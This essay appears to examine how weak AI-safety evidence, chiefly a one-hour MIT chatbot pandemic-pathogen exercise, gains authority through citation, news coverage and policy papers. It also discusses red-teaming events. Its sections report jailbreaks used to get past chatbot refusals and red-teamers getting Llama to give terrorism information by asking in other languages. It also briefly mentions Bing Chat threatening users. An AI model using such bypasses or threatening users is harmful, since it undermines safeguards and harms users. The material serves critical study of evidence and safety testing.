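NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, shows how stretched peer review is. *The Role of AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Khuong, Guyon and colleagues, 2025) reports that its main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025 and accepted 5,290. It had 20,518 reviewers, slightly fewer than one per paper. Each paper needs several reviews, so each reviewer has to read several papers.

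In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain that NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but does not expect them to verify every line, let alone rerun the experiments. Rapid growth has also made it harder to match papers with reviewers who know the subject.

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees independently review some of the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of those papers, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers at random would disagree on about 38% of them, and each would reject three-quarters of the other's choices. Peer review did clearly better than chance, but a single decision is still weak evidence of whether a claim is right.

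### AI-generated work

Reviewers now also have to consider whether a team understands its own code. For *Quick Build, Careful Check?*, Zhou, Serebrenik and Nolte (2026) interviewed four participants from different teams at a 28-hour hackathon in central Europe. The event was about AI in general, and its projects included a farm logistics app and a chatbot for a language with little training data. All four participants used AI to write code and to learn unfamiliar subjects, and three used it for documentation, slides or other text. One said their team could not have finished in two days without AI.

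None of the four participants reported team rules about AI, but all tried to check or adjust what it produced. One participant's team always edited the output, after its model had repeatedly invented things. Another described checking code line by line and comparing one model's answers with another's. That comparison can expose an error that only one model makes, but not one that both make.

The hackathon participants could not always check the AI's work as much as they wanted. A software engineer working on a data science problem "couldn't really judge a lot of the time" whether the AI was right. A computer science student normally asked for code in small pieces that were easy to review, but had to accept larger ones during the hackathon and worried afterwards about not being able to explain everything. These are four people's accounts of their own behaviour at an event that rewarded skilful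 use of AI, so they cannot show how common such problems are. Newcomers at an AI safety sprint would probably recognise both problems, since they often work outside their expertise and have little time.

AI can now produce a complete but poor paper with no human help. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original researchers then reviewed the resulting papers. The agents had done all the engineering, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small artificial or hand-picked datasets, and had presented negative results as substantial findings when their tests were too weak to support them. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and newer models may do better. Even so, reviewers can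 no longer take working code and a full set of sections as a sign that someone thought the experiment through. They need to spend more time checking whether the experiment answers the question.

AI reviewers could help with some of this. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never received an acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the problems the human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of improving the research. AI models are less dependable at choosing between projects. In *InsightPro*, GPT-6 Astra's scores agreed with the experts' scores about as well as the experts agreed with one another, except on soundness. On the 92 pairs in *TASTE*, the best model chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time.

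Zhou and colleagues suggest that hackathon judges should check whether participants can explain their submissions. At the April event, each judge wrote five or six reviews, so a ten-minute call with each team would have taken a judge about an hour. Judges could have asked why the team chose its sample, which result would have changed its mind, and what a particular piece of code does.

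## How citations and press coverage add authority

A sprint finding can gain authority without anyone repeating the experiment. Journalists report it, researchers cite it, and policy writers cite the researchers, until a reader sees several respectable sources that all depend on the same few hours of work. Asking what each citation is for helps readers tell whether this has happened.

Writers cite a study as evidence when its results are a reason to believe the sentence, as an example of a concern when they only want to show what danger people have in mind, and as background when they are directing readers to earlier work. One way to tell these uses apart is to imagine that the study is worthless. "Chatbots help novices plan biological attacks" would lose its support, but "some researchers worry that chatbots will help novices plan biological attacks" would still be true. *CiTO, the Citation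 Typing Ontology*, a scheme from 2010, lets writers record citations and their types in a form that computers can read. But every citation looks the same in an ordinary reference list, and words such as "may" and "could" often leave a citation's purpose unclear.

### Greenberg's study of a medical belief

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced one claim through the medical literature. The claim was that muscle fibres in patients with sporadic inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, produce beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein then injures the fibres. Greenberg searched 766 papers, found 242 that discussed the relevant molecules, and recorded what each one stated and which papers it cited in support. A second researcher checked this work for 17% of the papers.

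Ten of the papers reported measurements directly relevant to the claim. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and six weakened or contradicted it. Three of the six came from independent laboratories, which studied 35 patients in total. A typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres, but these laboratories found no affected fibres in 28 patients and at most five in each of the other seven. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers, which Greenberg calls citation bias. Rivalry between laboratories does not explain it, because two of the rarely cited papers came from the same laboratory as the four supportive ones.

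Greenberg uses "amplification" to mean the growth of a claim through citations to papers that contain no data on it, such as reviews. A citation path is a chain of papers, each citing the next, and 63% of the paths ran through one review. Between 1996 and 2007, the number of supportive citations grew sevenfold, to 636, while the number of supportive paths grew 777-fold, to 220,553. Paths multiply faster than citations because a new paper that cites an older one also connects to every path leading from it. If a review cites ten papers that each cite the same experiment, it adds ten paths to that experiment without adding any data.

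Greenberg's third term, invention, covers several ways of producing a fact by citation alone:

- **Transmutation** turns a hypothesis into a fact. One paper had proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it for the statement that they come before other damage.
- **Diversion** changes the meaning of a result. One study had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, and three papers cited it as confirmation.
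- **Dead-end citations** lead to papers that do not address the point at all. They made up nine of the 37 citations for the idea that the protein appears early.

Greenberg did no experiments on the disease, so the study cannot establish whether the claim is true. It does show that the claim's standing in the literature poorly reflected the data. When Greenberg simulated a network in which every supportive statement also cited the critical findings, five of the six neglected papers became authorities too.

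Researchers have since used similar methods in other fields. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, a 2014 review of surgery for bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, describes a "frenzy of mutual citation" among researchers who believed in the operation. An article that questioned its effectiveness received only two citations in the citation network. The 2025 study *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* mapped citations among thousands of documents and measured how many citation chains ended at a document that gave no source or did not make the claim.

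Citation bias can occur only when there is contrary data to ignore, and there may not be any yet for a new sprint finding. Amplification and invention can occur with only one experiment. Both happened with the one-hour classroom exercise at MIT.

### The exercise in the news

Soice and colleagues released their preprint in June 2023, and news stories followed within weeks. Axios' *Another AI threat*, published on 16 June, described the participants as undergraduates, whereas the preprint describes them only as non-scientist students and instructors. Axios also reported that the chatbots had provided "information not commonly known among experts". The preprint contains no such statement, and notes that the laboratory protocols the chatbots pointed to were the ones an expert would identify. Axios had spoken to Kevin Esvelt, the senior researcher, so the detail may have come from him, but readers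 had no way to check it.

Axios kept the important caveat that designing a virus on a screen is not the same as making it in a laboratory and successfully releasing it. The story also reported that many leaders in the life sciences saw AI threats as a distraction from more mundane failures in handling pandemics. It did not mention that the exercise lacked a comparison with web search, or include the acknowledgement that the exercise was not a rigorous set of experiments.

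MIT News, which lists press coverage of MIT research, then repeated the story's references to the undergraduate class and to information that experts did not commonly know. Its entry credits Axios, but someone who finds it on MIT's website could reasonably assume that MIT was describing its own research.

The headline of Business Insider India's *AI chatbots helped college students come up with new pandemic pathogens* (2023) wrongly describes the pathogens as new, while the story's opening summary refers to information about causing a new pandemic. The chatbots had named four viruses that scientists had already described in published papers.

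The most inaccurate headline was The Decoder's *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses*. Nobody in the exercise created anything. According to the preprint's summary, AI "threatens to allow" untrained people to acquire such viruses. The headline presented that threat as an existing ability and replaced acquiring with creating. The article also called the exercise a field study by "Cambridge and Harvard Universities", probably because the preprint lists affiliations with addresses in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The one researcher listed under Harvard was at its Graduate School of Design.

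The rest of The Decoder's article is closer to the preprint. It mentions the classroom, MIT and the one-hour limit, and attributes the findings to the research team, but it omits the researchers' statement that chatbots could not yet take a non-expert through the whole process. Science|Business, a news service covering research policy, says the experiment would "send shivers down the spine", but makes clear in its introduction that the chatbots' instructions were incomplete.

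Journalists added errors of their own, but the preprint had made its claims easy to exaggerate. A reporter who relied on its abstract and summary would have seen the forecast but not the caveats about method.

### From the news to the research literature

Researchers also strengthened the wording. In June, Sandbrink (2023) wrote in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* that language models had "enabled" students to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour. Soice and colleagues had written only that the chatbots "suggested" them. "Enabled" implies that the students could not have identified the pathogens by other means, or not as easily, but the exercise did not measure this uplift.

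A caveat can also appear later in a chain. The version of Sandbrink's essay quoted in 1a3orn's *Propaganda or Science* says it "remains an open question" how much better language models are than search engines at teaching such subjects. The corresponding passage in the June text lacks this sentence.

1a3orn also quotes a paper on catastrophic risks from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. The paper cites the MIT exercise for its claim that AI models like ChatGPT can provide "step-by-step instructions" for creating the deadliest known pathogens, such as influenza and smallpox. In the preprint, the chatbots gave students links to protocols that scientists had already published, and the groups ran out of time before they could ask a chatbot to walk them through one. Soice and colleagues also considered the smallpox virus out of reach for non-scientists. The exercise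 did not demonstrate the capability that the Center for AI Safety described, though the chatbots might have had it.

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), uses the exercise more cautiously. It argues that some highly capable models will be too risky to release with public weights, at least initially. It cites Soice and colleagues together with Sandbrink in two places. In one, the citations serve as evidence for the hedged claim that AI models "may therefore reduce the human expertise required" for dangerous biological and chemical research.

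The other pair of citations comes in the recommendations. The GovAI team write that models too dangerous to release may include those that "can materially assist development of biological and chemical weapons". They don't state that any existing model can do this, so the citations could be examples of a concern. But a reader who sees two references after that phrase could easily conclude that researchers had found such a model.

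### The audit

1a3orn traced the biological citations in the GovAI policy paper. Some were background. Two described AI agents that used GPT-4 to carry out chemistry, and 1a3orn pointed out that human experts had built much of the necessary knowledge into these systems, in one case by supplying 17 specialised tools. The paper also cited a statement from a meeting convened by Helena Biosecurity to support a sentence about "pressing concerns" over biological risks from AI. 1a3orn accepted that the statement showed people were concerned, but not that their concern was justified.

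Other citations were to documents from AI companies. The GovAI team wrote that GPT-4 could re-engineer "known harmful biochemical compounds". The only relevant passage 1a3orn could find in OpenAI's report referred to compounds "publicly available online". The GovAI paper also said a tester had used GPT-4 to design a new molecule and order it to their house. According to 1a3orn, the tester had given GPT-4 four additional tools, including a chemical synthesis planner, and the chemicals resembled a cancer drug.

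Anthropic's statements were the strongest evidence 1a3orn found. Biosecurity experts had spent more than 150 hours testing the company's models, and Anthropic concluded that models without safeguards could speed up misuse compared with internet access alone, a comparison the MIT exercise did not make. It judged the effect likely to be small at the time but growing, with serious risks possible in two to three years. But Anthropic did not publish the data, and outsiders could not tell whether its experts had spent a similar amount of time looking for the same information online.

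That left two works that 1a3orn classed as attempts at science: Sandbrink's essay and the exercise by Soice and colleagues. Sandbrink's essay reported no experiment, and both it and the Helena statement cited the exercise. The GovAI paper cited all three documents, but only the exercise had any results from people using chatbots. 1a3orn concluded that, apart from the company statements, the paper's evidence ultimately rested on this single uncontrolled exercise.

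1a3orn checked only the GovAI paper's citations on biological risk and assumed that its other citations were of similar quality. 1a3orn also took the paper to represent the wider debate, on the grounds that many people in AI policy had praised it. A commenter pointed out that all four people linked as examples were co-authors of the paper. One of them added that the linked comments expressed pleasure at having contributed and complimented the lead author, rather than praising the paper as good and thoughtful. 1a3orn's use of these comments was an example of what Greenberg calls citation diversion.

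### The dispute over the audit

The audit opened by describing the GovAI paper as an argument for banning powerful open models. Several readers objected that the paper did not call for a ban on existing models. Its recommendations include risk assessments before release, alternatives such as staged release, and government oversight when the stakes are high enough. A footnote to the recommendations states, "we do not claim that existing models are already too risky", and says that the paper makes no prediction about the next generation.

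1a3orn admitted paying too little attention to the distinction between current and future models, but argued that the paper was inconsistent about it. Taken literally, the footnote reduces the recommendation to not releasing a model whose risks outweigh its benefits, which nobody disputes. Earlier in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, however, the GovAI team call it "prudent to assume" that the next generation could be capable enough to pose extreme risks. 1a3orn thought the detailed policy proposals made sense only if the danger was near.

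The two passages are compatible, because people can prepare for a danger without predicting it. But they need some reason to focus on one danger over others, and the GovAI team cited the exercise as part of that reason. The footnote answers the charge that the paper exaggerated what existing models could do, but it doesn't make a one-hour exercise with 2023 chatbots better evidence about later ones.

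Some readers thought the poor abilities of current models were beside the point. One compared spending hours reading online about how to build a web application with asking ChatGPT to build it, and expected future models to become similarly helpful with biology. 1a3orn replied that the post criticized the quality of the evidence people were offering for restricting future models, and was not mainly an argument against restricting them. The reader's forecast could be right, and has become easier to believe as models have improved, but that doesn't mean the exercise supported it.

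Another commenter accepted the complaint about missing controls but disagreed that the GovAI paper "vastly misrepresents" the evidence, as the audit had claimed. The commenter found the paper's use of the OpenAI and Anthropic material somewhat misleading but thought it was reasonable to say that models had "nascent capabilities" in scientific research. This assessment seems fairer than the audit's, since most of the paper's claims contain "may" or "could". A GovAI co-author also agreed with part of the criticism, about both the quality of the cited literature on biological risk and how strongly the paper had conveyed the case.

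The hardest objection to assess came from an employee of SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where some of the exercise's researchers worked. Biosecurity researchers often have evidence they consider too dangerous to publish, such as realistic ways for a non-expert to make a pandemic virus. The employee suggested that these researchers base their views partly on such evidence, and that critics who see only the public part will find the case weaker than it is. The employee also acknowledged that someone who has misinterpreted a secret example is still wrong, and that outsiders cannot correct the mistake.

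1a3orn answered that an organisation asking for new laws on the basis of secret information has to be "absolutely above reproach" in its public reasoning. 1a3orn said it should state what evidence would change its mind and pay trusted critics to work with it. The SecureBio employee liked this approach, but pointed out that democracies already base laws on secret intelligence, for example about nuclear weapons. Both positions are reasonable, but neither makes the exercise better evidence, because citing a work adds nothing to the evidence it contains. If the real reasons for concern were secret, policy papers could have said so and cited the exercise as an example.

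Readers also argued about how so little evidence had become so influential. 1a3orn found that Open Philanthropy had funded SecureBio, Helena, Sandbrink, the Center for AI Safety and GovAI, and suggested two explanations. Either the funder was curious and the missing control group was an oversight, or it had paid for science just good enough to be cited in a footnote in papers supporting a policy it already favoured. A commenter who had worked for a research organisation funded by Open Philanthropy could remember only one project that the funder had initiated, and noted that it had also supported the Future of Humanity Institute, where one researcher had argued that developing a working weapon is a much bigger obstacle than acquiring the knowledge.

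Another commenter blamed deference instead of money, saying that people working on AI alignment regarded biology as outside their field and accepted headline results without checking. The commenter admitted to having done this. Greenberg describes a similar process, an information cascade, in which people find it advantageous to accept the prevailing view over any information of their own. Many of the researchers who repeated the claim about muscle disease may not have known that contrary data existed. An information cascade can happen without dishonesty, and this explanation fits the comments better than the suggestion that a funder bought the result.

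### The exercise in later work

1a3orn's criticism was noticed, unlike the critical papers in Greenberg's network. MATS included it in a curriculum on AI safety strategy in March 2024, and several later forum posts link to it. Readers therefore have a good chance of finding the objections if they look up the debate on LessWrong, but not if they come to the exercise through an Axios story or a reference list.

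A literature review posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in May 2026, almost three years after the preprint, covers trials that compared people using language models with people who had none. The exercise had no such comparison, so it does not appear in the review's table of trials, but the reviewer cites it in the text as evidence of the kinds of guidance that models can give once a user has got round their safeguards. This use is mostly fair, because the exercise could support a claim about what models can do.

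Even this review changes a detail by attributing the guidance to "jailbroken" models, meaning ones whose safeguards a user has bypassed. According to Soice and colleagues, two groups used jailbreaks only to get past occasional refusals, and the third met no refusals at all. The review's wording therefore makes the safeguards of 2023 look more effective than they were. It also describes results from long-superseded chatbots in the present tense.

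The table shows how the wording changed, using the kinds of claim introduced earlier.

| Source | Wording | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, abstract, June 2023 | "the chatbots suggested four potential pandemic pathogens" | Capability |
| Soice and colleagues, conclusion of the abstract | "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible" | Forecast |
| Axios, June 2023 | "even provided information not commonly known among experts" | Capability, with an added detail |
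| Business Insider India, headline, June 2023 | "helped college students come up with new pandemic pathogens" | Uplift, with known viruses now new |
| The Decoder, headline, 2023 | "allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses" | Uplift, as an existing fact |
| Sandbrink, June 2023 | "enabled non-scientist students to identify" | Uplift |
| Center for AI Safety, quoted by 1a3orn | "providing step-by-step instructions about how a person could create them" | Capability, beyond what the exercise tested |
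| *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, 2023 | "may therefore reduce the human expertise required" | Uplift, hedged |
| Forum review, May 2026 | "can provide direction toward reverse genetics protocols" | Capability, limited to jailbroken models |

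## How policy documents use sprint findings

Sprint findings reach policy work by four routes. Researchers may treat a finding as a reason to run a better study, or policy writers may cite it as evidence. A sponsor may commission a sprint to supply material for a report, and officials may run an event themselves. A weak experiment can do a lot of harm if a rule depends on it, but it does little if it only leads researchers to run a better one.

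### A reason to run a better study

A controlled study at RAND, a US policy research institute, cites the MIT classroom exercise as background. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, published by RAND in 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest tested whether chatbots make plans for a biological attack more workable. They were prompted by "ongoing discussions, concerns, and disagreements", and a footnote gives eight examples. One is the preprint by Soice and colleagues about the classroom exercise. Another is a piece by the AI researcher Andrew Ng, whose title calls fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". The footnote cites the preprint as an example of the debate, so its accuracy doesn't depend on whether the exercise was sound.

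Mouton and colleagues wanted to replace "anecdotal evaluations", in which researchers find problematic outputs in particular scenarios, with "systematic evaluations" that measure the risk. The classroom exercise fits their description of an anecdotal evaluation, though they don't name it as an example. Unlike the exercise, their study had a comparison group. They randomly assigned some teams to use a chatbot and the internet, and others to use the internet alone.

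None of this shows that the exercise led to the RAND study, and it was at most one reason among several. Mouton and colleagues also mention the lack of established ways to assess such risks, and an October 2023 executive order in which President Biden required companies to test whether their most advanced models could help produce biological or nuclear weapons. A later study of biology tasks that people do on a computer, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), also cites the hackathon by Gopal and colleagues.

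Raising a question is probably the best use of a sprint finding, because the people who use it only need to believe that the question is worth asking. But a vivid demonstration can draw money and attention towards one danger and away from others that nobody can demonstrate in an hour.

### Evidence for a conclusion

The GovAI paper on open models cited the classroom exercise, by Soice and colleagues, as evidence that AI may reduce the expertise needed for dangerous research. Staff at the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress, reached a different conclusion in a short paper, *Risks of AIxBio* (2024). They wrote that language models "do not significantly increase the risk of the creation of a bioweapon", since the models offer nothing beyond what is already on the internet. They cited the RAND study and an article in *Foreign Policy* for this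 conclusion. Neither of the MIT exercises is among the paper's ten sources.

The NSCEB staff were right to prefer a study with a control group, but they drew a broader conclusion from it than it supports. Mouton and colleagues at RAND found no statistically significant difference between attack plans made with and without a chatbot, and suggested that chatbots did not substantially increase the risks of attack planning. Creating a weapon also takes laboratory work, which the teams in the study did not attempt. The researchers added that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker. The NSCEB staff did limit their conclusion to "at this time". They also argued separately, without citing a source, that a chatbot cannot supply the hands-on training needed to alter a virus.

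Citation can exaggerate reassuring claims in the same way as alarming ones. In a statistical test, a "significant" difference is one that chance would rarely produce, but most readers of a policy paper take a "significant" increase in risk to mean a large one. A small study can easily miss an increase that a government would care about.

The staff also wrote in the paper, correctly, that few empirical studies measure the actual risk. They supported this with a link to the home page of Helena, the organisation whose statement on AI and biology had cited the classroom exercise, so readers have to guess which of Helena's documents the staff meant.

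### Experiments made to order

A sponsor that commissions a sprint can choose the subject and explain what kind of result would be useful. The Cooperative AI Foundation did this with its 2023 hackathon on multi-agent risks, run with Apart Research, and later published the report that drew on it, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025). The report describes three ways groups of agents fail: they may share a goal but not coordinate, come into conflict, or cooperate when people want them to compete. It also covers seven factors that make such failures more likely.

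Hammond and colleagues wanted to base their account of these risks on real events, earlier research or new experiments wherever possible, rather than speculation. Their 13 case studies include the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden plunge in US share prices, and the effect of pricing algorithms on German petrol stations. An appendix describes the case studies as "partially generated" at the hackathon.

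The first case study is a small, new experiment in which researchers trained two copies of GPT-3.5 on rules for making way for emergency vehicles. One copy learned the American convention of moving to the right, and the other learned an Indian convention of moving to the left. A third model described pictures of road scenes to both copies, and each then chose what to do. Copies without this training failed to clear a path in 2 of 40 simulations, while the trained pair failed in 31 of 40 (77.5%).

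Chance cannot plausibly explain a gap that large. However, the result follows fairly directly from the set-up, because each model did what it was trained to do. The experiment reasonably illustrates how two competent agents can fail together, but it does not show how often cars will block ambulances, since a manufacturer would presumably train a car on the rules of the country it drives in. In the terms used earlier for headline claims, the experiment supports a claim about capability, although the precise percentage makes it look like a claim about a rate.

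The box on this experiment describes it as something "we created" and gives the number of simulations, but doesn't state whether the work began at the hackathon or how long it took. A table classifies the case studies by type, and a second appendix gives further details of three of them, including this one. This is better labelling than most citations provide. Even so, a policymaker may see "experimental evidence" in the abstract, read only the main text, and miss the appendix that mentions a hackathon.

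The report is also not an independent endorsement of the hackathon's results. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier of Apart Research is among the report's organisers, and Esben Kran, also of Apart, is a contributor. People who saw the experiments at first hand are less likely to misdescribe them than someone copying a claim from a news story. But the people choosing the examples had reason to look for failures, because a team whose agents coordinated perfectly would have had no obvious place in a catalogue of risks.

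The report's main recommendation is that developers should test AI systems together as well as separately. This recommendation would still be justified if any one case study were removed, and probably if all the new experiments were, because the stock market and petrol station examples support much the same point.

### Events that officials run

Governments have mostly used a kind of sprint called red-teaming, in which people deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses. The White House's *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (2023) describes a large public red-teaming event held in August 2023. The White House announced that the event had "demonstrated how external red-teaming can be an effective tool" for finding new risks, although the organisers were still analysing the results and planned to provide a full report later.

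In October 2024, Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that runs AI evaluations, held a smaller exercise with "an undisclosed U.S. government partner" at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) gives the organisers' account. The participants came from the 30 highest scorers in an online contest with 457 entrants, which Humane Intelligence had run alongside a pilot programme of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that develops technical standards. Entrants had tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser make factual errors, and a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

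At the conference, two teams attacked products that four companies had submitted for testing. The exercise was unusually relevant to policy because the organisers also used it to examine whether NIST's official guide to the risks of generative AI (AI 600-1) was useful to testers. Kennedy and colleagues call the results "scientifically significant" but give no figures.

According to The Decoder's press article *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, the participants found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards and got Llama to share information about joining terrorist groups by asking in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati. Some of the risk categories in NIST's guide were reportedly too vague to be useful. The article does not exactly match the account by Kennedy and colleagues. It puts the number of participants at about 40 and places the exercise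 inside the NIST programme that Kennedy and colleagues treat as a separate, earlier event.

The official report never appeared. A participant who helped write it confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), noting that "it was January 2025", the month the US presidency changed hands, and telling readers to draw their own conclusions. According to The Decoder's summary of *WIRED*'s reporting, people familiar with the matter said the report's backers withheld it to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said that releasing such studies had already been "very difficult" under President Biden. NIST and its parent department declined to comment. The non-publication is well supported, but the evidence for the motive comes mostly from anonymous accounts, and the former employee's remark suggests that the change of president was not the only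 obstacle.

Because of the secrecy, outsiders also cannot tell how different the 139 methods were from one another, how often each one worked, or whether the companies have since blocked them. Company representatives attended, so some of the findings may have led to repairs. But other developers could not learn from the findings, and NIST's readers could not see the evidence that parts of its guide were too vague. A student team that posts its code after a weekend gives readers more to check than this exercise did, even though the exercise involved the government and selected its participants much more carefully.

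Kennedy and colleagues argue that public exercises help governments meet their responsibilities for AI and serve the public interest. That argument is much weaker if the public never sees the results. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, raises the questions of when to use red-teaming and who should take part. The CAMLIS exercise suggests that organisers should also decide beforehand who has the power to publish.

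### Evidence without peer review

Some policy documents collect and assess the research of a whole field. The best known in AI safety is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report is meant to inform people who make policy recommendations, but it makes none itself.

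An earlier version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), states that the field moves quickly and that "not all sources used for this report are peer-reviewed", but commits its writers to citing only high-quality ones. Under this rule, the writers can cite a sprint preprint that hasn't been peer-reviewed, but only if they judge it to be high-quality.

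In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for some risks, such as harms from AI-generated media. For others, particularly risks from future models, they rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis, and they point out the gaps. Subject experts review early drafts. A panel of national nominees, a group of senior researchers, and representatives of companies and civil society then review the combined text. These reviews should catch sources that the writers have misread or overstated, but the reviewers are no more likely than conference reviewers to rerun an experiment.

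An asterisk warns readers when a for-profit AI company published a reference or more than half of its authors work at such companies. Of the first 12 references, 11 have an asterisk, mostly because they are companies' own descriptions of their models. The asterisk shows who might have an interest in the result, but not whether anyone reviewed the work. For example, neither a post on METR's blog nor an article in the journal *Computational Linguistics* has one. A hackathon report by four students wouldn't have one either, so a reader would need to look up the entry to find out what it was.

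The glossary sets a stricter test for uplift studies, which it defines as studies that compare people who have an AI model with a relevant baseline, "such as internet access without AI use". Neither MIT exercise qualifies. Definitions like this may protect policymakers better than a general promise of quality, because a reader without expertise in biology can apply them to a source in a few minutes.

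### The dispute over acting early

Bengio and colleagues say policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly. If governments act too early, they may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) repeats both the idea and the name. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because Yoshua Bengio chaired the first report and co-chairs the panel that wrote the second.

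Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed one way out of the dilemma in an online article in 2024 and, with more co-authors, in *Science* in 2025. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes and criticises the 2024 version. That version argues that scientific understanding should inform AI policy, which nobody in the dispute rejects. It also argues that policies differ in how far they commit a government, and that the risks behind a "highly committal policy" should "meet a high evidentiary standard". The group also wants research on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what existing technology makes possible, an idea close to 1a3orn's principle of substitution. On their argument, a government should establish the marginal risk before it adopts a drastic rule.

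The premise about commitment is the most important one, and it is easy to defend because a mistaken ban can stop useful work for years, and the people who would have benefited may never know. But the premise sets no standard for modest policies. The 2024 article supports evaluation, red-teaming, incident reporting and a registry, although Casper and colleagues complain that it gives regulators no particular role in them.

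Casper and colleagues start instead from the premise that the evidence available to policymakers is a biased sample of what AI does. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft never published a report explaining why its Bing Chat threatened some users in early 2023. Some harms are hard to measure, and there is no data on an unprecedented disaster before it happens. AI researchers are unrepresentative of the people AI affects, and many receive money from the companies that regulation would restrict. If all this is true, a government that acts only on existing evidence will keep neglecting the same kinds of risk.

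Casper and colleagues next argue that regulation can itself produce evidence. A law can require developers to test their models, keep records and report accidents without restricting what they build. They say that refusing to pass such a law for lack of evidence would be "counterproductive", because the law is how the government would get the evidence. They set out 15 aims for policies of this kind and conclude that Brazil, Canada, China, the European Union, South Korea, Britain and the United States could do substantially more.

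Casper and colleagues support this with the history of tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which called for more research for decades in order to delay regulation. The comparison shows that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that any particular demand is one. They also report that the 2024 article did not disclose the ties that five of its 17 authors had to for-profit companies. This is a good reason to read the article carefully and to want better disclosure, but it has no bearing on whether drastic policies need strong evidence.

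The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, and Bommasani and Casper both belonged to the writing group for the 2026 International AI Safety Report. One side focuses mainly on policies that restrict people, and the other on policies that inform governments. Bills that do some of each are harder to judge. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill on the safety of the most advanced models, and wrote that regulation must be "based on empirical evidence and science". Casper and colleagues treat the veto as an example of the standard they oppose. Whether it was a mistake depends on how heavily the bill would have committed the state, which can't be determined from either side's general principle.

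### Both arguments and the classroom exercise

Suppose a legislature had considered two proposals in June 2023, with the classroom exercise as its main evidence. One would have banned companies from releasing the weights of any model more capable than GPT-4. The other would have required developers to run a controlled test of biological uplift before releasing such a model and to publish a summary of the result.

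The ban fails the test that Bommasani and colleagues propose because it is highly committal and an hour of questions without a control group does not establish marginal risk. The argument from biased evidence does not justify the ban either. If the available evidence is incomplete, some risks may well be unmeasured, but that doesn't make a weak measurement of one risk any stronger.

The testing requirement is much easier to justify because it needs only a plausible question, which the exercise supplied. A finding of no uplift would also have been useful. Casper and colleagues would presumably support such a rule, and the 2024 article also supports evaluation. They might still disagree about its cost, since a good controlled trial is expensive and a small developer might not be able to afford one.

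The biases that Casper and colleagues describe mostly hide harm, but sprints also have biases that exaggerate it, because judges and journalists favour striking results. A policymaker reading a company's safety report should ask what harm it leaves out, and one reading a prize-winning sprint report should ask about the teams that found no harm. The CAMLIS exercise shows that governments also withhold findings, which a disclosure rule limited to companies would not cover.

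Gopal and colleagues present a harder case, because their claim concerned the release of weights. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it. If a government waits for proof and the danger turns out to be real, it cannot undo the delay. If it acts too early, it can repeal the rule, but researchers will have lost time with the model. This difference supports a temporary hold on release while someone runs a controlled test. A hold is a smaller commitment than a ban and would need less evidence.

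A temporary hold would not settle the forecast that Gopal and colleagues made about future models. Casper and colleagues concede in a footnote that forecasts of marginal risk "will always be speculative to some degree". Because such forecasts stay uncertain, a testing rule would have to apply again to each new generation of models. The footnote's examples of research on marginal risk include a 2023 work by Sandbrink, presumably the essay that cited the classroom exercise, so even critics of high standards of proof can end up relying on that one-hour exercise.

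Developments after 2023 made it hard to settle the matter with a single decision. RAND's controlled study did not find the uplift that a ban would have assumed in the models of summer 2023. A legislature that treated this result as final would have been poorly prepared for 2025, when several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out meaningful help for novices. The companies had not shown that their models gave such help, but they acted because they could not show that the models were safe. This reversed the burden of proof applied by the NSCEB staff, who had been reassured by the lack of evidence that models were dangerous. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues still found it difficult to assess how far material obstacles, such as getting equipment and ingredients, hold back someone who has the information.

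## Later trials of the claim that chatbots help novices cause a pandemic
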